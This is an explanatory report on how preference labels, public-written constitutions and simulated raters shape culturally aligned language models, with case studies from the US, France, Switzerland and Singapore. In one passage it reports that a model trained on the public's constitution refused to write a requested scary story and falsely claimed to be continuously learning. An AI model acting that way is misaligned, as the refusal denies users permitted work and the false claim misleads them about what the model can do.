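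The reward models did well on safety in every language. They did worst on values, where their accuracy varied considerably between cultures. The weaker models' scores also changed more in response to superficial changes, such as rewording or translating an answer, than to a change in the cultural fact itself. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) likewise found that some AI judges almost always rated an English answer higher than one in the language of the question, while others did the reverse.

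CARB tests local knowledge better than it tests values. It accepts only one answer per question, although its questions about values come from the World Values Survey, where people in the same country give different answers. It also gives one score for Spanish and one for Arabic, so it can't show whether a reward model that suits Spain would suit Mexico.

The evidence therefore supports reusing labels across languages for tasks such as mathematics and summarising, with more caution where a language has little data. Labels for local knowledge require questions about the place and labellers who know the answers. There is almost no evidence on contested values, because Dang and colleagues used a test that avoided cultural references, Guo and colleagues dropped the most divisive topics, and Aakanksha and colleagues used labels from GPT-4. In the five-country survey, Indian participants chose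 between Hindi and English, so any difference between the two groups could come from schooling or region. Assigning bilingual Indians to a language at random would isolate the effect of language.

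## Can the public write the rules instead of rating responses?

A preference label records a choice without the reason for it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who complains, in nonsense words, of having a flurk in their glooben. One reply apologised for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asked for English. A longer reply asked what the two words meant. The rater preferred the longer reply and wrote that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. Anyone who saw only the label might conclude instead that the rater liked detail.

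A developer can avoid this guesswork by asking people for rules. The public can also understand and debate written principles more easily than thousands of raters' choices, as Caputo argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026).

Rules can also cover situations that raters seldom see. Bell and colleagues compared raters' explanations for their labels with general statements that PRISM's participants had written about how AI should behave. The explanations were mostly about direct, correct answers, while participants mentioned tone, fairness and safety far more often in their general statements. A well-behaved model rarely produces a dangerous reply, so raters have few chances to reject one. The researchers used an AI model to turn both kinds of text into a constitution, and people overwhelmingly preferred it to one inferred from labels alone.

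### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, Huang and colleagues at Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write the rules. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching on race.

Participants also needed to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had attracted junk answers. The researchers assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product have not recently read about it and discussed it. The sample therefore represents Americans in general less well than it represents those who were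 following AI. For communities with little exposure to AI, Huang and colleagues recommend teaching participants about it first.

Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote 30 times before writing a statement. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements and deliberately included some that conflicted with each other. For example, one put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare.

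The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution cannot fulfil, such as having the AI report crimes. That left 275 statements. Based on the votes, an algorithm then sorted the participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.

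To choose among the statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. For each statement, it multiplies together the share of each group that agrees:

consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2) × …

Suppose 70% of a country's people are devout and 30% are secular, and they vote along those lines on statements about how a chatbot should speak to someone in mourning.

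| Statement | Devout who agree | Secular who agree | Whole country | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer religious comfort to everyone who is grieving | 95% | 15% | 71% | 0.14 |
| Never raise religion first | 30% | 90% | 48% | 0.27 |
| Ask whether talking about faith would help | 88% | 86% | 87% | 0.76 |

The first statement would easily win a referendum, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.15, or 0.14. Because the formula ignores group size, the secular 30% can block a rule as effectively as the devout 70%.

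Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which two groups can reach if about 85% of each agrees. The median score was 0.70, so fewer than half the statements qualified. The opposing statements about the common good and individual liberty both scored too low to qualify.

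After merging similar statements, the researchers had 75 principles. They rewrote each one as an instruction for comparing two responses, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the human preference labels that taught both models to be helpful. The public's rules therefore replaced Anthropic's rules about harm, but training for helpfulness still relied on raters.

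### What did the public's rules change?

About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

The two models were about equally capable. The public's model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the other. The public's model also showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test that asks questions with too little information to answer and checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on access. However, the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so repeating the training could change the size of these gaps.

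The public's model matched Americans' political opinions slightly less closely than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, which fits the participants' request for an impartial model. Someone can hold strong political views without wanting a chatbot to share them.

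It is unclear whether Americans liked the result. Paid American raters found the two models about equally helpful. On harm, the models were 22 Elo points apart, which means raters would prefer one of them in about 53% of comparisons. It is unclear which one, because the paper's text calls this measure harmlessness and its table calls it harmfulness.

Differences were easier to see in individual answers, though the researchers wrote their prompts to bring out those differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained that the landing was real, while the other model took no position.

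### How OpenAI turned ratings into rules

OpenAI already had a long set of rules, the Model Spec, for how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including India, Kenya, Mexico and Japan. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

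Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI then had its own GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

This doesn't mean that 80% of people approve of the rules. The Model Spec is open to interpretation, and OpenAI acknowledges that another model might apply it differently. GPT-5 was also trained on human preference data, so it might have agreed with many participants even without the Model Spec. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

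OpenAI looked for rule changes that would reduce the disagreements. Researchers proposed some after reading participants' explanations, and a model proposed others. The researchers caught some things the model missed, such as participants' wish for a chatbot to notice indirect hints of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, OpenAI changed its wording on political content but did not accept proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular audiences.

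OpenAI had reasons to keep the final say. A participant who sees one persuasive political message may reasonably find it harmless, but the company has to consider the effect of someone generating a million of them. However, OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, so nobody knows whether the participants would have recognised the proposals as their own.

The study also produced a public dataset, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). For each prompt, participants saw six ready-made criteria for a good response and rated each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own criteria, which nobody else rated. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

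One version keeps all the criteria, even those that contradict each other. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. It dropped the criterion about Islamic context, which shows how this filtering can remove a minority's view. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

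The researchers tested the criteria on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the project. Individuals preferred the response that better met the criteria slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria predicted the group's average ranking better, matching about 75% of its comparisons. The researchers used the criteria to score finished models and did not report training a model on them.

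For a national model, the method used to collect the dataset is more useful than the rules in it. About 17 people helped judge each prompt, fewer than one for each of the 19 countries. A developer in Kenya could not use the dataset to learn what Kenyans want a chatbot to say about polygyny, but could ask several hundred Kenyans the same questions in Swahili.

### Exercises outside the United States

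Taiwan has used Polis to consult citizens on policy, most famously in 2015 on how to regulate Uber. Those consultations informed rules for companies, not the training of a model. OpenAI's exercise included people living in India, but only those who could read English, and its headline results combine all 19 countries. The exercise led to changes in a rulebook, but OpenAI did not report comparing models trained with and without those changes.

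Switzerland has gone further with a national model. *Apertus* (2025) describes how the model's developers wrote a charter themselves, surveyed Swiss residents about it, and then used it to train the model.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, with Denmark as the main example, in which citizens keep suggesting and challenging rules and a committee of citizens and developers decides which to adopt. The researchers have tested the plan only in a computer simulation and have not trained a model on its results.

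### Can the majority still impose its rules?

Group-aware consensus protects a minority well if it is large and distinctive enough to form its own opinion group. Smaller or less distinctive minorities can be outvoted within a larger group. Suppose members of a religious minority vote like their neighbours on most subjects, so they are placed in the same opinion group and make up 8% of it. If they all reject a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.92 × 1, or 0.92, and passes easily.

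The cut-off is also harder to reach when there are more groups. A statement needs about 85% support in each group to reach 0.723 with two groups, and about 94% with five. A developer who copied the American cut-off in a more divided country might therefore end up with very few rules.

The scores are also quite noisy. If the American votes were spread evenly, each statement received about 139 votes, about 49 of them from the smaller group. An agreement rate of 85% based on 49 votes has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The cut-off was so close to the median that chance probably decided whether some statements were included.

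Selecting for consensus also leaves out the questions on which people disagree most. Americans agreed on a lot. For the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were about 75 points apart. But if people in a country cannot agree on whether a chatbot should raise religion with a mourner, the constitution will have no rule on this, which leaves the choice to the model that compares responses.

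Beltoft and colleagues would keep such disputes in the constitution. The committee would mark a rule as contested if people still disagree about it after an informed discussion, the disagreement is about values, and it divides identifiable groups. It would then print a minority version beside the main one, and draft both itself so that they are equally well written. A model could then present both views, follow the main version by default and the other in certain settings, or refer the matter to a person. People could also see from the record whether the same group kept losing. This is more honest than dropping the subject, although somebody must still choose the default.

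### Are the principles too vague?

One of the public's principles was "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." People who disagree about which qualities are good could all vote for that. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) points out that applying such a principle requires a value judgement, which moves power from the public to the model that compares the responses.

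Even a clearer principle can have effects its supporters might not expect. The public's constitution favoured the response that was "least scary", and the resulting model refused to write a scary story about death when a user asked for one. Another principle favoured responses that indicated learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model falsely replied that it was continuously learning from new data, whereas the model trained on Anthropic's constitution said it was not. Participants had voted without seeing examples of how a model might apply their rules, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing some next time.

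Konya and colleagues had the public set goals for how a chatbot should handle mental health, and had experts write rules to achieve them. About 300 Americans discussed what the chatbot should achieve and avoid, seven mental health experts refined the resulting goals, and about 300 people voted on them. Support for the final sets of goals was 96–98%, and at least 92% in every demographic group the researchers checked. In an earlier project that asked Americans to approve a mental health policy instead of goals, support was 76%.

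The experts then wrote 9 to 27 rules for each of three kinds of conversation. An AI model scored 65 responses against the rules, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with experts' judgements of how well the responses served the goals. The researchers did not tune a model with this method.

The division works well when people share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Nearly everyone wants a suicidal user to survive, and a psychiatrist knows better than most people what might help. Even so, experts were often unsure whether a rule would help achieve a goal. On average, the share who thought it would help was only 35 percentage points higher than the share who thought it would hurt. The method is less useful when people disagree about the goal itself, for example about whether comfort for the bereaved should include God.

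### How much do researchers change what the public wrote?

The researchers in the American experiment made many choices on the public's behalf, from the screening questions to the final wording. They based seven of their 21 opening statements on Anthropic's constitution, and at least five of those are recognisable in the public's constitution. Part of the overlap between the two documents therefore came from the researchers. Huang and colleagues doubt that the opening statements made much difference, since participants eventually had 275 to vote on. That is plausible for the list as a whole, but people who joined early were more likely to see the opening statements and may have imitated them.

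Rewording a rule can also change its meaning. Two responses can both satisfy "AI should be respectful", but "Choose the response that is most respectful" always favours the more deferential one, even if the other is respectful enough and more useful.

Some editing is unavoidable because a model cannot learn much from hundreds of overlapping and misspelled statements. Huang and colleagues limited their own influence by having two or three people merge statements independently and then settle their differences. They also published the votes and the original statements so that critics can check the work. Preference labels also depend on the developer's choice of instructions and prompts.

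The most useful safeguard is to ask the public to approve the edited version. Konya and colleagues did this by putting the experts' revised goals to a vote. It would have been easy to ask the 1,002 Americans, or a new sample, whether the 75 principles still meant what people had intended.

### Must the developer follow the rules?

Nothing obliged Anthropic or OpenAI to adopt what the public proposed. Beltoft and colleagues use the planning theorist Sherry Arnstein's scale of citizen participation, which classes consultation without any duty to act as tokenism. They think such consultation is still useful because it can reveal problems that experts miss, but that a developer should state plainly how much power it is offering. They admit that their own process cannot prevent a committee from ignoring citizens.

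Giving citizens binding power carries the opposite risk, that an organised group will take over the process. In the Danish proposal's simulation, 1,000 citizens submitted rules to a committee of 25 developers and 25 citizens chosen by lot. The process remained reliable until more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert harmful rules.

That robustness depended heavily on the assumption that no developer ever acted in bad faith. When at least three quarters of citizens were malicious, a committee with 75% developers still kept out almost every harmful rule, while almost every rule let in by a committee with 25% developers was harmful. Giving the company more votes will not reassure a critic who distrusts it. Even when every citizen was honest, the committee still had about 465 items waiting at the end and had added only 77% of the harmless proposals to the constitution.

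A government that commissions a national model can write the public's role into the contract, which volunteers in a company's study cannot do. It could require the developer to adopt each approved rule or publish a reason for refusing, and let an independent body decide whether the reason is good enough. The developer could still refuse a rule that was illegal or dangerous.

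## Can an AI model stand in for a nation's raters?

A developer who cannot find enough raters in a country may try to simulate them. One way is to tell an existing model whom to imitate, which is called demographic prompting. For example, *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) prompts a model to answer a survey question as an average human being who was born and lives in a given country. Other prompts describe an individual by age, religion and job. The alternative is to train a model on labels from real people in the country, so that it can judge new replies as they would.

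Simulated raters are cheap and fast. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of personalised chatbots, paid 530 people £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes each, or about £5,500 in all. For *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026), two small models attempted 34.6 million survey answers on a university's computers.

Simulation could also cover people whom platforms do not reach. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) describes NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas, a set of invented people whose age, education, occupation and region match official statistics. Such a set can include elderly farmers in the same proportion as the country does, but the model still has to supply their opinions.

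*PRISM-X* tested whether an AI model could stand in for people judging chatbots. Its participants, from 52 countries, had all supplied ratings for PRISM two years earlier. They compared four models, and GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment. The simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real ones, but on individual judgements they matched people far less well than people matched themselves. The simulated participants also raised different topics, resembled one another more, and were more swayed by a reply's position. A developer choosing between finished models might find the ranking useful, but preference tuning depends on judgements of particular replies.

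### Telling a model whom to be

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 countries, including India, Kenya and Egypt. One prompt told the model to answer as a person from the country, and another asked it to predict how such a person would answer. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the country's answers each prompt closed.

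| Model | Answer as a person from the country | Predict that person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6% | 11% |

No prompt could have closed the whole gap, because the researchers compared the model's single answer to each question with the answers of a divided population. Even so, most of these figures are low. The gains were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

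Wang's experiment compared simulated and real answers to 42 questions in 30 European countries. When the prompt gave only a person's gender, age and birth year, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, but adding details such as education, income and politics brought no consistent gain. The models seemed to apply one assumption about each country to everyone there, and they were almost useless for predicting individuals' answers. The real survey results of neighbouring countries, averaged together, gave a better estimate of a country's average answers than any of the simulations.

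Both studies used survey questions. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) reports a test closer to preference comparison. In it, 1,991 Chilean adults made 39,820 choices between pairs of policy proposals, and nine open models chose between the same pairs while role-playing each person. The models matched the real person's choice 51–57% of the time, where chance is 50%. On a smaller set of choices, three of the models reached 53–61%. A Bradley-Terry model based only on each proposal's popularity among Chileans reached 68%.

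Showing the two proposals in the opposite order changed 17–31% of the models' choices. The simulated Chileans were also too alike. When the researchers mapped people by their choices, the simulated population had at most about 6% of the real one's variance. The same pattern appeared in France and Brazil. Labels from these simulated people would overstate a majority's lead, as also happens when raters hide their disagreement to get paid.

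Demographic prompts can also make a model worse at representing the people they describe. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models against 43,402 judgements by 971 people, who had rated how offensive, polite or intimate English texts were. Without demographic information, the models best matched White and college-educated raters. The researchers also named a group in the prompt and checked whether the model's spread of ratings moved closer to that group's.

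For models tuned to follow instructions, the average effect was close to zero. Small gains for groups such as White people, men and college graduates offset losses for women and for Black and Asian people. The loss was largest on offensiveness. Telling a model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving about 30% of its ratings one step further from theirs on the five-point scale.

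The models exaggerated the differences between groups. Black raters found the texts more offensive than average by 0.052, but naming a Black rater in the prompt raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, yet naming a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Models that had not been instruction-tuned moved closer to every group's ratings, so instruction tuning may be responsible for the exaggeration.

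Adding more demographic detail to a prompt does not reliably bring a model's labels closer to people's. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available attributes on five small open models and five English tasks. Agreement with people was usually highest with one to three attributes and never highest with all of them. On toxicity, giving Mistral a rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation raised agreement from 0.276 to 0.323, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On politeness, adding race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

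Part of this peak may be luck. There are 56 ways to pick three attributes out of eight but only one way to use all eight, so the best three-attribute score has many more prompts to come from. This kind of luck cannot explain Llama's loss, which comes from comparing a single prompt with no demographic prompt.

### Training one model per country

In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used the Community Alignment labels to train separate models for the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. They started each model from Llama 3.1 8B and translated all the Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian material into English. For each label, another AI model used five theories from psychology and the study of culture to explain why someone with the rater's age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics might prefer the chosen reply. The researchers then trained each country's model on the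 replies and these explanations with direct preference optimization. Each model later wrote its own explanation before choosing a reply.

The researchers then had each model play people from its country and compared the answers with real data. They used a personality questionnaire, questions about cultural norms from CultureBank, opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, and moral questions from the World Values Survey. The baselines were the original Llama, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and CultureLLM, a model trained on survey answers. All received the same demographic descriptions. Gemini was the strongest baseline overall. The table gives its score followed by the country model's, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

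| Country | Personality | Norms | Values | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.644 / 0.656 | 0.507 / 0.772 | 0.630 / 0.672 | 0.787 / 0.802 |
| India | 0.719 / 0.728 | 0.390 / 0.714 | 0.760 / 0.788 | 0.717 / 0.722 |
| Brazil | 0.550 / 0.565 | 0.397 / 0.490 | 0.694 / 0.708 | 0.726 / 0.708 |
| France | 0.640 / 0.650 | 0.480 / 0.558 | 0.735 / 0.730 | 0.681 / 0.650 |
| Italy | 0.709 / 0.720 | 0.401 / 0.608 | 0.710 / 0.715 | 0.754 / 0.771 |

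The country models beat the best baseline by 8.59% on average, but most of that lead came from norms. They led Gemini by an average of 0.19 on norms, 0.02 on values and 0.01 on personality, and tied with it on morality. Gemini was a weak baseline on norms, since even the original Llama beat it in every country. The Indian norms test had only 59 questions, so its score could be off by about 0.10.

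It is also unclear how much the raters contributed. A version trained on their labels without the explanations scored lower overall than Gemini in Brazil, France and Italy, so much of the improvement came from an AI model's account of why Brazilians or Italians choose as they do. Two specialists checked whether the explanations applied the theories well, but that doesn't show whether the explanations matched the raters' real reasons.

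In another test, the country models predicted PRISM participants' choices better than Gemini did (68.7% versus 63.5% for Brazil). Agarwal and colleagues counted only one PRISM participant from Brazil, so the Brazil result is weak evidence about Brazilians.

Training can make a model more accurate by teaching it the majority's answers. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026), training on World Values Survey answers from 12 countries raised a model's share of exactly correct answers from 49.7% to 57.9%. Always giving each country's most common answer would have scored 63.2%. The trained model kept only half of the real spread of answers overall, and only 11% for Nigeria, compared with 70–87% for the rich Western countries. Making its output more random barely helped.

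A trained model may also learn about the particular raters in its data instead of the groups they belong to. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B on five sets of labels from American raters. Adding each person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for raters it had seen in training, mainly those with a unique combination of traits, which in effect identified them. For new raters, the same information added almost nothing to what the model could predict from the text alone. These traits explained little of the variation in the labels, so there may not have been much to learn, and the study could not test nationality. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that labels from urban graduates can teach a model how villagers would choose.

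### Who can check the stand-in?

A developer cannot know whether simulated Kenyans choose as Kenyans do without asking some Kenyans. This problem is greatest for the groups that simulation is supposed to reach, such as elderly villagers. Without labels from real elderly villagers, the developer cannot check the simulated ones, and any villagers recruited for that check could supply the preference labels themselves.

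Existing surveys can partly solve this problem. The Korean study checked its invented people against a national survey, and Dey and colleagues used published data instead of recruiting new raters. But telling a pollster that religion is important is different from choosing between two condolence messages, and a model might imitate one well and the other badly. The published survey results may also have been in the model's training data. Since accuracy varies by subject, a check on religion doesn't show that a model's answers about trust in the courts are accurate.

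Asking more AI models is a poor substitute for asking people, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that such shared errors can reduce a large panel to a few effective votes. The usual formula for k judges whose errors have a correlation of r is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 32 judges and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 1.9.

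A developer cannot safely limit human checks to labels the model is unsure about. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where a model gave a text a label that none of its human raters had chosen. Larger models tended to be more confident in these labels than smaller ones.

### What can a small human sample save?

Checking a stand-in takes fewer people than replacing it, so a developer can let AI label everything and have residents label a random part. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses the human labels to estimate the AI's bias and then removes it:

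estimate = AI average on all items + (human average − AI average) on the checked items

Suppose an AI model labels 10,000 comparisons between spiritual and secular replies and chooses the spiritual one 80% of the time. Residents label a random 400 of these comparisons. On those 400, the AI chooses the spiritual reply 82% of the time and the residents choose it 66% of the time. The AI is 16 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 64%.

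With plenty of AI labels and the best weighting, the share of human labels saved equals the square of the correlation between the AI's labels and the human ones. If that square is 0.4, 240 human labels combined with the AI labels give the same precision as 400 human labels alone. Arawjo suggests 0.4 as the point at which an AI judge becomes worthwhile, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

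Simulated nationals fall well short of this. If people and the AI each choose each option about half the time, the correlation between their choices is twice the agreement rate, minus one. The 57% agreement in Chile then gives a correlation of 0.14, whose square is 0.02, so the developer would still need 392 residents instead of 400. Raising the squared correlation to 0.4 would take about 82% agreement. OpenAI's early contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and an AI that agreed with people that often would save about a fifth of the labels.

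AI can do better when the task has a defined answer. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose which reply better expressed a given value in 120 hand-labelled comparisons. It was right 86% of the time for secular and traditional values and 78% for self-expression and survival values. By the same calculation, the squared correlations are about 0.5 and 0.3. Mixed designs should therefore save the most when raters apply a guideline and the least when they report their own preferences on contested questions.

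Even close agreement between AI and human scores does not justify skipping the correction. In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of finding a difference that did not exist was often highest when the scores agreed almost perfectly. The usual margins of error are also no longer valid if developers keep adding human labels until the result looks convincing. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tries to solve this problem.

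Prediction-powered inference corrects an average, but it doesn't correct the individual labels that a reward model learns from. An AI that first learns from human labels can produce better individual labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers gave AI models nearly the same guideline as their human raters, along with up to eight labelled examples.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes using a small set of human labels to train a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity, then using the classifier to label the rest of the dataset. The researchers compared a model tuned on the classifier's labels with one tuned on 50,000 original labels, a hundred times as many as the classifier was trained on. In a small test with human judges, the model tuned on the classifier's labels won under one tuning method. It lost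 under direct preference optimization, though it still clearly beat a model tuned on random labels. A developer could try this with a few hundred labels from a representative sample, but the labels would have to cover the subjects on which the country disagrees.

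## Who has supplied the labels for national models so far?

France, Switzerland, Singapore and Korea have brought local judgement into AI in different ways, but none of the projects described here tuned a model on the choices of a representative sample of residents. France collects votes from whoever visits a website. Switzerland and Singapore have relied heavily on AI models made elsewhere. Korean researchers surveyed thousands of people but used the answers to test models.

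### Votes from volunteers in France

France's Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate run compar:IA, a public website that opened in October 2024. A visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one, so all of the labels come from people. By February 2026 visitors had written over 600,000 prompts, about 89% of them in French, and cast over 250,000 votes (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026).

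The voters are unpaid volunteers. They need no account, and the site doesn't ask for their age, education, occupation or place of residence. This protects privacy and makes voting easy, but nobody can tell a vote cast in Lille from one cast in Brussels, or give more weight to underrepresented groups. Termignon and colleagues say that users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools. Outreach through schools and universities adds to the skew. In 2026 the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site through PIX, a national platform for digital skills.

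The prompts are skewed too. Nearly a third concern science, technology or education. People are reluctant to enter confidential information on a site that may publish it, so the data contain relatively little about legal or medical work. The operators also remove whole conversations that appear to contain personal data, about 5% of the total, so they may discard the vote of a user who describes a bereavement in detail.

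Developers can't train on all the remaining data, because the terms restrict replies from proprietary models and some open ones to analysis and evaluation. When the team surveyed people who had requested the data, only 25 answered, and about eight of them said they had used it to train models. It is therefore hard to tell how much these votes have influenced any French model.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) used 137,293 French-language votes in which the user picked a winner to estimate how a reply's presentation was related to its chance of winning, after accounting for which model wrote it. A reply with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, and a reply with more varied vocabulary had 17% higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, the reply with the extra bold text would win about 53% of the time. Tuning with a weak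 penalty (β of 0.1) would turn that small advantage into odds of nearly 3 to 1.

Bold text may sway voters, or careful answers may use more of it. This can't be determined from the votes, because nobody varied the formatting while keeping the words the same. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked second and third on the raw votes but fell to 15th and 24th after an adjustment for formatting, so their high ranking may reflect formatting rather than a national preference for French-made answers. But the adjustment also removes any real benefit of clear structure, and it did not bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability.

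French voters may not have unusual tastes in models. The ranking on the French state's site had a correlation of 0.79 with the overall ranking on LMArena, an international voting site, and 0.78 with LMArena's French-only ranking. The two correlations cover different numbers of models and are weak evidence about tastes on particular subjects. Still, they give no sign that the French site captured a taste that LMArena had missed.

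The data contain no user identifiers, so outsiders can't check whether a few enthusiasts cast many of the votes. A representative French panel could show how far the volunteers differ from the public.

### AI judges in Switzerland and Singapore

Apertus is a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. For the first version, released in September 2025, its developers scored replies on ordinary subjects with Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs selected by people and AI. On controversial subjects, they used a charter of their own.

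The charter's 11 articles draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism. The developers recruited 163 Swiss residents through Prolific and a university laboratory and asked how far chatbots should follow each article. *Apertus* reports average agreement of 97.3%, but this excludes neutral answers. About 91% of all answers were favourable. The respondents were not a representative sample, and principles such as preventing harm are easy to support before anyone applies them to a difficult case.

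Respondents also ranked the charter's articles by importance, and put knowledge and sound reasoning far ahead of everything else. They gave relatively low ranks to collective decision-making, long-term thinking and the handling of value conflicts, which include some of the charter's most distinctively Swiss ideas.

No resident judged how the model should apply the charter. The developers gave the charter's full text to Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and told it to rate each reply from 1 to 9 without explanation. Qwen then compared the five highest-scoring replies in pairs. To test Qwen as a judge, the developers had it make a good answer worse in steps and checked whether its scores fell accordingly. The test shows that Qwen can detect damage it introduced itself, which is easier than deciding which of two reasonable replies better fits Swiss neutrality.

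The developers took care to vary the candidate responses for controversial prompts. They had models answer as invented people and as a character based on the charter, which gave the judge a wider range of replies than repeated runs of one model usually produce.

AI has an even larger role in the newer version. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, took prompts from an existing preference dataset and discarded its replies and labels. They had 24 models write new replies, and a larger Qwen model scored these for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and following instructions. They then paired the best and worst replies to each prompt, which gave 245,898 pairs. They used these pairs only for the larger of the two Apertus models, which has 70 billion parameters. Both models also learned from replies they wrote during training, which another Qwen model judged.

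This general tuning raised the models' scores on a test of agreement with the charter by 21 to 23 points, although the scoring criteria were general qualities such as helpfulness. Much of the charter evidently covers qualities that developers everywhere want in a chatbot. This helps explain why so many residents approved of it, and why their approval reveals little about specifically Swiss preferences.

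In a further stage, the developers taught the model the charter directly. The model answered a prompt, and Qwen used the charter to write advice on improving the answer. The developers then trained the model to respond as it would with this advice, but without seeing it. They used 8,354 prompts from an English-language safety dataset, a narrow basis for teaching the values of a country with four national languages. In a trial, having the Apertus model criticise its own answers instead produced closer agreement with the charter but lowered mathematics performance by about 3%, so the developers kept Qwen.

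Only the 8-billion-parameter model received this stage before release. The 70-billion-parameter model appeared to lose ability in early trials, a problem that Xu and colleagues later traced to a configuration error. Corrected training improved the model's agreement with the charter by only 2.4%. The larger Apertus 1.5 model was therefore released without final-stage training on the Swiss principles that its developers published.

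Singapore pays for the SEA-LION models, but most of the people they are meant to serve live in other countries. The government began the programme in December 2023 with S$70 million, about US$51 million, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The main test of recent versions covers Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Of these, only Malay and Tamil are official languages of Singapore.

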